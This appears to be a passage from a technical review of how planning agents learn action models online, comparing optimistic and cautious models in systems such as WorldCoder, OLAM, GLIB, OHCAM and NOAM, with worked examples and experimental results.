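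Sreedharan and Katz also tried a pessimistic learner on the five Blocks problems, giving it data from up to 600,000 random steps. It learned enough to solve only the first problem, and needed about 548,000 steps to do so. This comparison favours optimism too strongly because the learners also differed in the quality of their data. The optimistic agent chose its own actions with the goal in mind, while the pessimistic one had to learn from random actions.

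Even the lifted version can fail very often. In a 16 × 16 grid where the agent had to find a key and open a door, finding a plan took 6.7 million steps. These steps took about 25 minutes in a simulator, but would take a robot 78 days at one action per second. Q-learning without such a plan had not reached the goal after 1,000 episodes. Experience from a smaller problem can help. In an 8 × 8 grid, starting with a model learned in a 5 × 5 grid cut the number of steps from about 368,000 to 143,000.

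### World models written as programs

Some recent agents use a language model to write the action model as a computer program. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write Python code that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. The program must reproduce everything the agent has observed and allow some sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a reward. If it breaks either constraint, GPT-4 revises it.

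The second constraint is a narrower kind of optimism than in the earlier methods. WorldCoder chooses one program that fits the evidence and includes a way to succeed, rather than combining everything that might be possible. The program may omit true transitions, so the lack of a plan would not prove a task impossible. The advantage is that a language model can use general knowledge to propose likely rules, whereas the most permissive model initially allows the robot to enter the kitchen by picking up a key.

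The constraint also helps an agent that does not yet know what earns a reward. If the agent is told to open the door with the key and has never touched the key, the program may predict a reward for touching it. This prediction is false, but it leads the agent to the key.

Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the number of actions in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K measures how varied the candidate programs are. It is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some candidate explains all the others but not that one. Each failed prediction gives the agent a new independent observation. There can be at most K of these, and reaching each takes at most D actions. The proof assumes that the planner is optimal, that the true rules are among the candidates and that the agent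 always has a program that meets both constraints. The bound does not remove the password problem, because K is at least 1,024 for the door with ten switches.

In experiments, how much optimism helped depended on how often the agent received rewards. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent learned a usable model in 50 actions, but the optimism constraint made little difference because random moves earned some reward. In Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with keys and doors, an agent that started each environment afresh could solve the harder ones only with the constraint. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent earned nothing on any of the four types of task without the constraint, but typically succeeded with it in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps.

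Two systems from 2026 developed the idea further on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose 25 public games have 183 levels. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many levels the agent clears and how few actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

An optimistic plan tests only what lies on the way to an expected reward. If the program doesn't represent a mechanism in the game, no plan will include it. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) therefore combines optimistic plans, which it describes as "goal-directed falsification", with separate experiments on objects and actions whose effects are still uncertain. The system scored 84.3 with GPT-5.5 and 78.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Without the part that tracks uncertainty, the score with Claude fell to 58.2. In nine games where the two versions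 cleared different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both correctly modelled nearly all the effects they had seen. The reduced version therefore did worse because it gathered less evidence, which is consistent with Mehta and colleagues' decision to have agents set some goals purely to learn.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies WorldCoder's two constraints differently. The system blocks every action in the game until its program reproduces all past observations. It searches the program for a promising goal and a route to it only after that check succeeds, and it stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction. Twin scored 93.3 and cleared 179 levels, while the same language model in an ordinary coding system scored 61.1. That comparison removed all of Twin's special components at once, so it does not isolate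 the effect of the check on past observations. A system can also score highly without an explicit model. Skoutnev and colleagues report that Prime Agent, which has none, scored 95.5 with Claude Opus 5, but only 78.3 with the language model that Twin used.

Even when Twin's program fitted everything seen so far, it mispredicted the results of 20.1% of actions. Most of these errors did little harm because the agent could repair the program and continue. The exception was a game with a hidden countdown, where Twin could test each idea about the right order of actions only by trying it. Twin spent 647 of its 701 actions on one level and scored 32.7, while the ordinary coding system, which relied on trial and error, scored 44.8.

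## Travelling on known actions to test one unknown action

An optimistic plan can contain several steps that the agent has never tried, and any of them may fail. An agent that wants to learn can limit the uncertainty to one step. It uses actions it already understands to reach a state where an attempt would be informative, and then makes that one attempt. Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*, built a learner called OLAM on this idea. (PDDL is the standard language for writing action models.)

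### What OLAM records and when it tests

OLAM assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that preconditions only require facts to be true, and that an action always has the same effects. For each action it keeps four records:

- *Possible preconditions.* These are the facts that held in every success so far, as in the pessimistic model.
- *Confirmed effects.* These are the changes OLAM has seen the action make. A fact that became true is an addition, and one that became false is a deletion.
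- *Possible effects.* These are changes that OLAM has neither seen nor excluded. A fact that was false before and after a success cannot be an addition, and one that was true before and after cannot be a deletion.
- *Failed combinations.* After each failure, OLAM notes which possible preconditions were missing. At least one of them must be a real precondition.

An action is worth testing in a given state if any of three conditions holds:

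1. Some possible preconditions are missing, and OLAM has not yet recorded a failure with that combination missing.
2. All possible preconditions hold, and the action might make a false fact true.
3. All possible preconditions hold, and the action might make a true fact false.

Under the last two conditions, tests of preconditions can fail but tests of effects cannot, because the list of possible preconditions always includes the real ones.

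In each round, OLAM uses a planner to find a route to any state where some action meets one of the conditions. The planner works with a cautious travel model, which requires all possible preconditions and predicts only confirmed effects. The agent follows the route, tests the action and updates its records. OLAM stops when it can't reach any state that offers a test. It collects the information that an optimistic model would need, but uses it only to choose tests, not to plan routes.

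### One round at the kitchen door

Suppose the kitchen robot has opened the door once, in an earlier task. It was at the door with the key in its hand, the door was closed, and the light was on. It has also learned that it can walk to the door with or without the key. In a new task, it starts at the table, where the key is. It has already tried and failed to open the door from there, and it has nothing left to test at the table.

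If the robot stood at the closed door without the key, only one possible precondition would be missing, and OLAM has no record of a failure with that combination. According to the travel model, the robot can get there in one step by walking to the door. The robot walks over and tries the door, which stays shut. The table shows how this failure changes OLAM's records for opening the door, and how a success would have changed them.

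| Record | Before the test | After the failure | If the door had opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible preconditions | at door, key in hand, door closed, light on | no change | at door, door closed, light on |
| Failed combinations | (at door, key in hand) | (at door, key in hand), (key in hand) | no change |
| Confirmed effects | door becomes open, stops being closed | no change | no change |
| Possible additions | at door, key in hand, light on | no change | at door, light on |
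| Possible deletions | at table, in kitchen, key on table | no change | at table, in kitchen |

The failure proves that the door needs the key, because nothing else was missing. The robot can next pick up the key and try to open the door from the table, which would show whether the robot has to be at the door. But "light on" stays on the list permanently, because the robot cannot turn the light off.

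In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Planning and Learning for Agents Acting in Unknown Environments*, Lamanna gives a similar example with a robot that moves between rooms. The robot doesn't know whether a move requires a link from the first room to the second, a link in the opposite direction, or both, so it looks for two rooms with a link in only one direction. Lamanna notes that early in learning the agent usually doesn't have to travel, because it can already run a test in its starting state.

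Testing one missing fact at a time matters more than the published condition suggests. Read literally, the condition rules out an attempt only if OLAM has already recorded a failure with exactly the same combination of facts missing. After learning that the door needs the key, the robot could still try the door with both the key and another fact missing, which is certain to fail. If an action needs four facts and the robot can reach every combination of them, it would fail 2⁴ − 1 = 15 times under this condition, although four failures, each with one fact missing, would be enough to learn what the action needs. An optimistic model would rule out the other 11 attempts after those four.

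### How a journey can still fail

An action can always be executed when all its possible preconditions hold. A journey can still fail because the planner relies on predicted states, and the travel model omits deletions that OLAM has not yet observed. OLAM can observe a deletion only if the fact was true before the action.

Suppose some keys carry a paper tag, and turning a key in a lock tears the tag off. The robot has used only untagged keys, so its travel model predicts that a tagged key will keep its tag. A plan to open the door and then hang the key on a hook that takes only tagged keys looks safe but fails at the hook. An unseen addition cannot block a step this way, because no precondition requires a fact to be false. It can only spoil the final test, if that test depends on the fact being false.

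Lamanna proves that whenever a journey fails to reach its intended state, an earlier step had an effect that OLAM had not recorded. OLAM records the effect as soon as it occurs, so each effect can cause at most one such failure, and the number of failed journeys cannot exceed the number of effects in the true model. There can be far more failed tests, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional fact.

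### What the two output models guarantee

When OLAM stops, it returns the travel model and a *stricter model*, which has the same preconditions and additions but assumes that every possible deletion happens.

Lamanna and colleagues call a model *correct* if every plan it allows works, and *integral* if it allows every plan that works. These terms correspond to soundness and completeness, except that a correct model may fail to predict some facts that will be true. The stricter model is correct from every state and for any set of objects. It never relies on a fact that an action might delete, so its plans cannot fail the way the plan with the tagged key did.

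The travel model is correct and integral only from the state where OLAM stopped and only for the objects it was working with. From there, the agent cannot reach any state where it could run a test, so any remaining gaps in the model cannot affect its plans. If no plan in the travel model reaches a goal, the goal is impossible from that state. The model may still be wrong for other starting states.

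The kitchen robot shows that the guarantee may be of little use. The robot has no action for leaving the kitchen. If it tries to enter as soon as the door is open, it gets in, and then every action it tries fails until OLAM stops. The travel model is then correct and integral from the kitchen, but only because the robot can do nothing there. The model may still wrongly require the light for opening the door. OLAM can learn more only if someone restarts it in another state.

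Lamanna and colleagues also prove that OLAM always stops, because each round changes at least one of its finite records. In practice, it may stop too early. AMLGym, a library for comparing model learners, includes an implementation of OLAM that by default gives the planner 30 seconds per call and discards some goals if there are more than 10,000. If either limit makes the program miss a reachable test, the travel model loses its guarantees. The stricter model's guarantees still hold, because its correctness depends only on what the agent has observed.

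An agent could avoid broken journeys by travelling with the stricter model instead, but that model can be very pessimistic. In 17 of the 23 domains that Lamanna and colleagues tested, fewer than half of its deletions were real, and in two domains only 10% were. With so many false deletions, a planner will find far fewer routes. Lamanna and colleagues removed all the false deletions by assuming that an action deletes only facts among its preconditions. That assumption is wrong in the Gold-miner domain, where it also removed some real deletions, so the stricter model lost its guarantee.

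### Results in 23 planning domains

For the experiments, Lamanna and colleagues generated ten small or medium-sized problems in each of 23 domains, mostly from planning competitions. The problems had between 3 and 241 objects and up to about 3.16 million grounded actions. In each domain, OLAM worked from the smallest problem to the largest, starting each one with the model it had learned so far. It needed only one problem to learn its final model in 14 domains, and it never needed more than five.

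The evaluation compares each learned model with the true one, item by item. Precision is the share of learned items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that OLAM learned. An unnecessary precondition therefore lowers precision, whereas in Aineto and Scala's tests on transitions, such excess caution lowered recall. The results for the travel model were:

| Part of the model | Precision | Recall |
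|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | 0.68 to 1 | 1 |
| Additions | 1 | 1, except 0.65 in Rover |
| Deletions | 1 | 1, except 0.54 in Rover |

The unnecessary preconditions were facts that were true in every state the agent could reach, like the light in the hall. They do no harm in the problem where OLAM learned them, but they can block a plan in a new problem where they are false. In Lamanna's example with rooms, if every link runs in both directions, OLAM will keep requiring both links and will not use a one-way passage.

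Rover, a planetary exploration domain, breaks one of OLAM's assumptions because some of its actions both add and delete the same fact. An observer who sees only the states before and after an action can detect at most one of these effects, so the low recall in Rover is partly due to how the domain is written.

To find out whether choosing tests helps, Lamanna and colleagues compared OLAM with a version that explores at random. They report average precision and recall of 0.99 and 0.92 for OLAM, and 0.45 and 0.63 for random exploration. OLAM's two numbers seem to be swapped, because its per-domain results average 0.92 for precision and 0.99 for recall. The numbers for random exploration may be swapped too, but they are much lower in either order.

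Lamanna and colleagues also compared OLAM with FAMA, the offline learner that Aineto and Scala used as a baseline. FAMA learned from ten recordings of ten states in each of 13 domains. OLAM's precision and recall were at least as high as FAMA's in every domain, and it took between 2 and 184 seconds, while FAMA took between 23 and 895. OLAM also executed fewer actions in every domain except Rover, where it executed 175 more. Because the two learners differ in their methods as well as their data, the comparison doesn't show how much of OLAM's advantage comes from its choice of tests.

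Lamanna and colleagues also report how many actions were executed but not how many attempts failed, which matters most for a physical agent. In Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, FAMA's recordings contained only about 100 actions and OLAM executed 96 fewer, which is only a handful. That number can hardly include the failed attempts OLAM must make before it stops, so the experiment cannot show how many failures each test involved.

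### Choosing goals at random

OLAM has to work out which states offer a test. *GLIB* (goal-literal babbling), by Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), uses a simpler method. The agent picks a small set of facts that it has never seen true together, and an action to try once they are true. For example, it might choose to stand where a key is lying and then pick the key up. It uses its current model to plan how to make the facts true, and takes a random action if it repeatedly fails to find a plan.

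GLIB's model is a single best guess rather than a pessimistic or optimistic bound, so any step of a plan may fail. In one example, the agent moves once and concludes that it can move anywhere. It corrects this only when a later plan takes it to a locked room. Chitnis and colleagues regard such failures as ideal because they provide useful data. They include the random action because the harmful error is failing to find a plan where one exists.

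Chitnis and colleagues prove that GLIB's model converges to the true one, provided a random agent would keep returning to every reachable state. Their environments meet this condition because each episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the next begins in a new starting state. The proof sets no limit on how many actions this takes. The methods of Mehta and colleagues have such limits, but Chitnis and colleagues describe those methods as intractable in practice.

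In tests on six domains, GLIB solved more planning problems than earlier exploration methods after the same amount of experience. In a grid world with keys and locked rooms, it sometimes needed about a hundredth as much data. Its best setting depended on the domain. Goals about kinds of objects usually worked better than goals about specific objects, but the agent soon ran out of new combinations in a domain with few kinds of facts.

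A new combination of facts is not always informative. Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* that GLIB did much worse in Baking-Large, a simulated kitchen with up to 2,523 grounded actions and about 1,600 facts. Baking two soufflés there can take more than 26 preparatory actions, so an agent that chooses actions at random rarely gets far enough to learn about the later steps.

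Feng and colleagues then measured how much better an agent could do with help from a program that knows the true model. The program demonstrated each kind of effect once, then directed the agent to states where its learned preconditions were wrong. If those preconditions included an unnecessary fact, the program sent the agent to a state where that fact was false but all the real preconditions were true. If they omitted a real precondition, the program sent the agent to a state where only that precondition was false. With this help, the agent learned reliably in Baking-Large. The demonstrations alone were enough in Gripper, a simple domain that needed only three transitions, but not in the others. No real agent has such a program, but the result shows that well-chosen tests matter more as the environment grows.

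### Testing where hypotheses disagree

An agent can estimate how informative a test will be from how much its hypotheses' predictions differ. Mehta and colleagues' planned exploration looks for states where two rules predict different results, and Mordoch and colleagues also prioritize actions that they expect to be informative. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, add probabilities to this idea, so that a difference between the predictions of two likely hypotheses counts for more than a difference involving an unlikely one.

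Their system, OHCAM, learns actions whose effects depend on the situation. Wiping a plate with a clean sponge cleans it, for example, but a wet sponge leaves water behind, and a can standing on the plate falls off. OHCAM starts with simple hypotheses and adds conditions only when the data call for them. It rates a hypothesis with c conditions and m wrong predictions in proportion to

α^c × ε^m,

where α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. A wrong prediction makes a hypothesis less likely but does not eliminate it.

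This helps with errors that can permanently mislead a version-space learner, such as the false failure the robot recorded when its gripper slipped in the dark. After that failure, the hypothesis that the door doesn't need the light has one wrong prediction. The hypothesis that it does need the light has none but includes one more condition. Jewett and colleagues set both α and ε to 0.1 in the robot experiments, so the two hypotheses are equally likely. A success in the dark would then make the correct hypothesis, that the door doesn't need the light, ten times as likely as the other.

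To decide what to try, OHCAM uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the hypotheses are evenly split over whether an action will work, the entropy is 1 bit, and if they are split 90 to 10 it is about 0.47. The value of a test is

H(success) + P(success) × the sum of H(effect) over all possible effects,

where H is the entropy of a prediction and P is a probability. OHCAM multiplies the uncertainty about effects by the probability of success because the agent sees an action's effects only when it works.

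OHCAM looks for tests by simulating sequences of four actions, each with a model drawn at random according to the probabilities. It considers up to 1,000 sequences in five seconds, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. Information that the agent is unlikely to reach counts for less. But unlike OLAM, OHCAM does not restrict travel to actions that a cautious model allows, so a journey can include several uncertain actions.

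Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM in six simulated domains. The table shows the average percentage of ten harder tasks that each method solved after 100 actions. Conditional-SAM, a safe offline learner, received recordings from a planner that had the true model.

| Domain | OHCAM | OLAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 20 | 100 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 0 | 60 |
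| Miconic | 100 | 0 | 82 |
| CityCar | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with OLAM is weak evidence about how to choose tests, because OLAM cannot represent the conditional effects in five of these domains. In Satellite, where the effects are in practice unconditional, OLAM may have run out of attempts. The limit of 100 attempts included failures, and Lamanna and colleagues had set no such limit when OLAM learned Satellite perfectly. OHCAM did worst in CityCar, where one effect occurs only when the agent destroys a road with a car on it, which rarely happened.

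Comparing the same learner on different data gives better evidence that OHCAM chooses its tests well. OHCAM did far better with data it had chosen than with data from random actions, and within 100 actions it did as well as it had with expert recordings. Other learners also solved more problems with OHCAM's data than with data from random actions.

Jewett and colleagues then used OHCAM on a real robot arm. In one experiment the arm stacked blocks, some of them magnetic, and in the other it cleaned a plate. It performed 250 actions in each, which took between 45 and 75 minutes, and about 5% of the data contained errors. The learned models solved all ten stacking tasks and all five cleaning tasks, although the researchers repeated any run that failed because of a perception or execution error.

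A person supervised all the robot experiments because some tests had irreversible effects or could damage the arm. For example, placing one block on another with a magnetic block in between put too much force on the arm's joints. OHCAM's formula measures only how much the agent expects to learn, so it would rank a dangerous test above a harmless one if the hypotheses' predictions differed more for the dangerous test.

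## Planning cautiously first and optimistically when that fails

OLAM and OHCAM choose actions for what the agent can learn from them. An agent that also has tasks to complete can plan with the pessimistic model first, turn to the optimistic model when the pessimistic model yields no plan, and explore only when neither gets it to the goal.

### An early system with two sets of preconditions

In the mid-1990s Xuemei Wang developed OBSERVER, a system that learned the operations for making machine parts to a given specification. Lamanna and colleagues count Wang's research among the seminal work on learning action models online. For each operation, OBSERVER kept both the most specific and the most general set of preconditions that fitted the evidence, according to van Lent and Laird's *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*.

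OBSERVER first learned from an expert's demonstrations. Its initial preconditions for an operation were all the features of the state in which the expert had used it, and it deleted any feature that was absent on a later use. Stern and Juba's safe learner narrows its preconditions in the same way. OBSERVER then practised on problems of its own, and it learned the general set only in this phase. The order makes sense because an expert makes few mistakes, and an optimistic model can't rule anything out without failures. When the two sets matched, OBSERVER treated the preconditions as correct.

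During practice, OBSERVER had to plan with operations that might still be incomplete or wrong, and repair a plan when a step failed. This contributed significantly to what it learned. OBSERVER could draw conclusions from a single observation because its domain had no noise or chance outcomes. Van Lent and Laird warn that the same approach could produce wrong or overly specific operations in other domains. NOAM, three decades later, also requires a domain without chance outcomes, in which the agent sees the whole state and detects every failure.

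### How NOAM divides an episode

NOAM works on one planning problem after another, and calls its attempt at each one an *episode*. It starts with no data and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a plan with the safe model. If it finds one, the agent carries out the plan and the episode ends.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan with the optimistic model. The agent follows this plan, and the episode ends if it reaches the goal.
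3. If the optimistic plan fails, or neither model has a plan, the agent explores for a limited number of steps.

NOAM uses the successes and failures from each episode to update both models.

For an agent that starts with no data, it matters how soon the safe model allows any action. The original safe learner for numeric domains, N-SAM, leaves an action out of its model until the data include enough varied successes of that action. With two numbers, such as a robot's load and battery charge, it needs three successes whose values do not lie on one line. With n numbers, it needs n + 1 successes that meet the equivalent condition, affine independence. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues) describes an improved version, N-SAM*, which is just as safe but allows an action in at least some states after a single success. NOAM uses this version.

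### Working out why an action failed

NOAM's optimistic learner, SVRAM, handles states that contain both true-or-false facts and numbers. When an action fails, SVRAM uses the safe model to determine whether the cause was an unmet *Boolean* condition (one about a true-or-false fact), an unmet numeric condition, or both.

The Farmland domain has an action that moves a worker from one farm to another. It requires the farms to be adjacent and the first farm to have at least one worker. Suppose the agent doesn't know these requirements, but has moved a worker between adjacent farms twice, once when the first farm had five workers and once when it had nine. If we ignore the other numbers in the state, the safe model allows the move between adjacent farms when the first has between five and nine workers. The table shows what SVRAM does with three failures.

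| Failed attempt | Safe conditions not met | Cause that SVRAM records |
|---|---|---|
| Farms not adjacent, 7 workers | adjacency | Boolean |
| Farms adjacent, no workers | number of workers | numeric |
| Farms not adjacent, 3 workers | both | none yet |

The safe conditions include everything the action needs, so if it fails when all the numeric ones hold, the cause must be Boolean, and vice versa. When safe conditions of both kinds are unmet, SVRAM sets the failure aside and reconsiders it at the end of each episode. If the agent later moves a worker from a farm with only two to an adjacent one, that shows three workers are enough, and SVRAM can attribute the third failure to the lack of adjacency. A failure that had both causes, such as non-adjacent farms and no workers, stays set aside permanently.

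For each Boolean failure, SVRAM records a *clause*, a list of missing facts of which at least one must be a precondition. Suppose that links between farms can run in one direction only, and that every success so far had links in both directions. A failure between two farms with no links gives the clause "outward link or return link", so the optimistic model allows the move if either link exists. If a worker then moves with only the outward link in place, the return link cannot be a precondition, and SVRAM deletes it from the clause. The outward link is now a definite requirement, so SVRAM can drop any other clause that contains it, because the requirement already covers that clause.

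### Separating successes from failures with straight boundaries

The numeric failures need a different treatment, since numbers can take endlessly many values. SVRAM looks for straight boundaries with all the successes on one side. With two numbers the boundary is a line, and with more it is a *hyperplane*, the equivalent in higher dimensions. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the method with an action that works whenever two numbers, x and y, both lie between −10 and 10. The successes fill a square and the failures surround it, so no single line can separate them. SVRAM therefore works on one failure at a time:

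1. It picks the failure closest to any success.
2. It draws a line with this failure on one side and all the successes on the other.
3. It crosses off every failure that the line excludes.
4. It repeats these steps until it has crossed off all the failures.
5. It removes any line that another line makes redundant by excluding the same failures or more.

A line drawn to exclude one failure to the right of the square also excludes others on that side, and SVRAM ends up with four lines. A suitable line always exists because the region where the action works is convex and each numeric failure lies outside it. The running time grows with the square of the number of numeric failures, which matters for a learner that updates its models after every exploratory step.

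SVRAM draws each line with a support vector machine, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from the points on both sides. The resulting model is therefore a guess. In the Farmland example, the failure with no workers and the success with five produce a boundary at 2.5. The optimistic model then rules out the move from a farm with one or two workers, although one is enough. The failure shows only that zero is too few, so a complete model would still allow the move with one or two.

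SVRAM's model is therefore broadly optimistic but not provably complete. After 80 episodes, its precondition recall in Farmland was 0.83, so it wrongly forbade 17% of the test actions that would have worked. The straight boundaries probably caused these errors, because the clauses exclude only what the evidence rules out, as long as SVRAM has classified the failures correctly. A task may still be possible when SVRAM's model has no plan for it, whereas the lack of a plan in Aineto and Scala's complete model would show that the task is impossible.

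The boundaries can also allow too much. In the Counters domain, the agent can subtract an amount from a counter only if the counter's value is at least as large. SVRAM learned this condition instead:

0.52 × value − 0.32 × amount + 0.01 × maximum ≥ −0.29.

The real condition does not depend on a counter's maximum value. If the value is 1 and the amount is 2, the first two terms come to −0.12, so the learned condition allows a subtraction that will fail.

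The way SVRAM predicts effects also makes it incomplete. It predicts that an action will make true every fact that held each time the action succeeded, right after it was taken. If the kitchen robot has opened the door only with the light on, SVRAM predicts that opening it in the dark will turn on the light, whereas Aineto and Scala's model would allow either outcome. The robot could therefore miss a plan that requires the hall to stay dark. This matters mostly at the start of learning, because after 80 episodes SVRAM predicted the true-or-false effects perfectly in every domain.

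### Choosing what to try during exploration

In most states the majority of actions are inapplicable, and many of the others are already familiar. A problem in Driverlog has nearly 12,000 grounded actions on average and can have as many as 89,144, so an agent that picks at random will waste most of its attempts. NOAM treats an action as uninformative in the current state if any of these conditions holds:

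- The safe model allows the action, so it is certain to work.
- The Boolean part of the optimistic model forbids the action, so it is certain to fail.
- Adding the current numbers to those of the past successes would produce a convex hull that contains a known numeric failure. The action is then certain to fail as well.

A robot's battery charge illustrates the convex-hull condition. Suppose the robot has climbed a ramp at 40% and 80% charge and failed at 20%, with the same load each time. If it could climb at 10%, it could also climb at every level between 10% and 80%, including 20%, where it failed. So it cannot climb at 10% and has no reason to try. These results don't settle whether it can climb at 25%.

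This test does not use SVRAM's numeric boundaries. In the Farmland example, the optimistic model forbids the move from a farm with one worker, but the test still counts the move as informative because the range from one to nine excludes the failure at zero. Exploration can therefore correct prohibitions that no optimistic plan would violate, which partly answers Mehta and colleagues' objection to models that forbid too much.

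Unlike OLAM, NOAM chooses only among the actions it can attempt in its current state. If none is informative, it picks one of them at random. OHCAM ranks the informative actions, but NOAM gives an attempt that could settle an important question the same priority as one that could settle a trivial question.

### What happened during training

Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM in nine domains. Driverlog, Depots, Rovers and Satellite come from the third International Planning Competition. Counters, Farmland and Sailing are also existing numeric domains, and the other two are Minecraft tasks in which the agent crafts a wooden sword or a pogo stick. Each domain had 100 problems that existing planners could solve given the true model. NOAM learned from 80 of them, one per episode, and was tested on the other 20. The researchers did this five times, holding out a different fifth of the problems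 each time, and averaged the results.

Whenever NOAM had to explore, it continued until it had completed 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts. A robot that made one attempt per second would need almost 14 hours to fail 50,000 times. The paper does not report how many attempts failed. Its results show how well NOAM learns when failures have almost no consequences.

The share of problems that NOAM solved rose over the episodes in every domain, and reached 100% within 20 episodes in Driverlog and Farmland. In most domains, the share solved with the safe model also grew, though in some, including Driverlog, it later fell. More data never makes a safe model forbid something it used to allow, but Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the planner runs out of time more often as the model becomes more complex.

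NOAM did less well in Rovers, Sailing and Satellite. Rovers has ten kinds of action and 26 kinds of fact, far more than any other domain has. In Sailing, the action that rescues a person depends on four inequalities. Satellite combines eight kinds of fact with six kinds of number, and the complicated conditions NOAM learned there made planning difficult.

To see what each component contributed, the researchers also ran four reduced versions. One used only the safe model and explored at random when it had no plan. Two used only the optimistic model, one with random exploration and the other with informed exploration, in which the agent preferred informative actions. The fourth used both models but explored at random. The table gives the average share of problems each version solved over all training episodes.

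| Domain | NOAM (both, informed) | Both, random | Optimistic, informed | Optimistic, random | Safe, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Depots | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Driverlog | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Farmland | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pogo | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Rovers | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
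| Sailing | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Satellite | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Sword | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The version with only the safe model did worst in every domain. In Counters, Depots, Driverlog and Farmland, every version with an optimistic model solved more than 90% of the problems, so changing the exploration method or adding a safe model made little difference.

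The full system's advantage was largest in Pogo and Sailing. With both models, informed exploration raised the share of problems solved from 0.24 to 0.75 in Pogo and from 0.30 to 0.67 in Sailing. Making a pogo stick requires a long series of preparations, and an agent that acts at random seldom gets far enough to learn the later ones. Adding the safe model to an agent that already used informed exploration raised the share from 0.58 to 0.75 in Pogo and from 0.34 to 0.67 in Sailing. Optimistic plans in Pogo often contain an action that fails, and most still did on the test problems after training, so a plan that is certain to work is very useful there.

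### When safe plans stop the agent from learning

In Rovers and Satellite, the agent solved more problems without the safe model. In Rovers, optimistic planning with informed exploration solved 0.66 of the problems, and NOAM solved 0.56. In Satellite, they solved 0.44 and 0.40. Each figure covers 400 episodes, so the differences are 40 episodes in Rovers and 16 in Satellite. The paper does not show how much the results varied between the five runs, and the 16-episode difference could be due to chance.

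Mordoch and colleagues traced the difference to problems that NOAM solved with the safe model and the other version solved with the optimistic one. The agent learns nothing about when actions apply from carrying out a safe plan, but an optimistic plan can include informative actions. The researchers conclude that optimistic plans may be useful even when a safe one is available.

The structure of an episode makes this conflict worse. NOAM moves straight on to the next problem when a safe plan succeeds, but explores for up to 100 successful steps when it has no working plan. The agent therefore learns most when its models fail, and once the safe model can handle the easier problems, the agent learns nothing more from them. Suppose the kitchen robot always starts in a lit hall with the key on the table. Its safe plan is to fetch the key and open the door as it has done before, so even after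 a hundred successful trips it doesn't know whether the door would open without the key.

The ablation supports this explanation better in Satellite than in Rovers. If reliance on safe plans slows learning, adding the safe model should also hurt an agent that explores at random. In Satellite, adding it reduced the share of problems solved from 0.43 to 0.28. But in Rovers the share rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, the best result of any version in that domain. The version that combined both models with informed exploration did badly in Rovers, and Mordoch and colleagues note that a random walk explored that domain better. One possible reason is that NOAM avoids familiar actions while any unfamiliar one is available, even though a familiar action, such as driving to another location, might lead to more to learn.

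### Deciding when to take the risk

NOAM's rule depends only on whether a safe plan exists. A better rule would compare what the agent might lose on the current task with what it might gain on later ones. Suppose an optimistic plan has a 50% chance of failing and losing the task, but trying it would teach the agent enough to raise its chance of completing each later task by one percentage point. With 75 tasks to come, the agent can expect to gain 0.75 of a task and lose 0.5, so it should take the risk. With ten to come, it can expect to gain only 0.1, so it should use the safe plan. If failure only means that the robot has to go back to the table for the key, the expected loss is much smaller and the risk is worthwhile even with fewer tasks to come.

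NOAM estimates neither quantity, since its test shows only whether an outcome is unknown. OHCAM could estimate the probability of failure from its weighted hypotheses, but it is harder to predict how much new knowledge will help with tasks the agent hasn't seen. The agent could at least check whether the optimistic plan contains any informative actions. If it contains none, the agent would learn nothing from it about when actions apply, and the safe plan is the better choice.

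The rule should also distinguish between a task that has no safe plan and one for which the planner ran out of time. NOAM turns to the optimistic model in both cases. But the agent can check any optimistic plan against the safe model one step at a time, which is much easier than searching for a plan. If the safe model allows every step and predicts that the plan reaches the goal, the plan is certain to work, even though the planner could not find it with the safe model in time. If the check fails, the agent knows which steps are uncertain before it acts.

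The agent can also learn without risking a task on an optimistic plan, by completing the task with the safe plan and then exploring for a while before moving on. The ablation did not include such a version. It would take more actions in total, and the goal state may offer little to test, so the agent might have to travel to informative states as OLAM does. Testing an action on the way to the goal would avoid that travel, but a successful test changes the state, possibly to one from which the safe model has no plan. After a failed test, the agent can resume its safe plan, because NOAM assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged.

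## How much coverage a risky trial buys

An agent can enlarge its pessimistic model without risk if someone else supplies recordings of successful plans. A risky trial is worth more when these recordings are scarce, so its value depends partly on how many a purely cautious agent would need.

### The price of never exploring

Stern and Juba proved that the following number of recorded plans is enough:

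m = (2 ln d) × |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ)).

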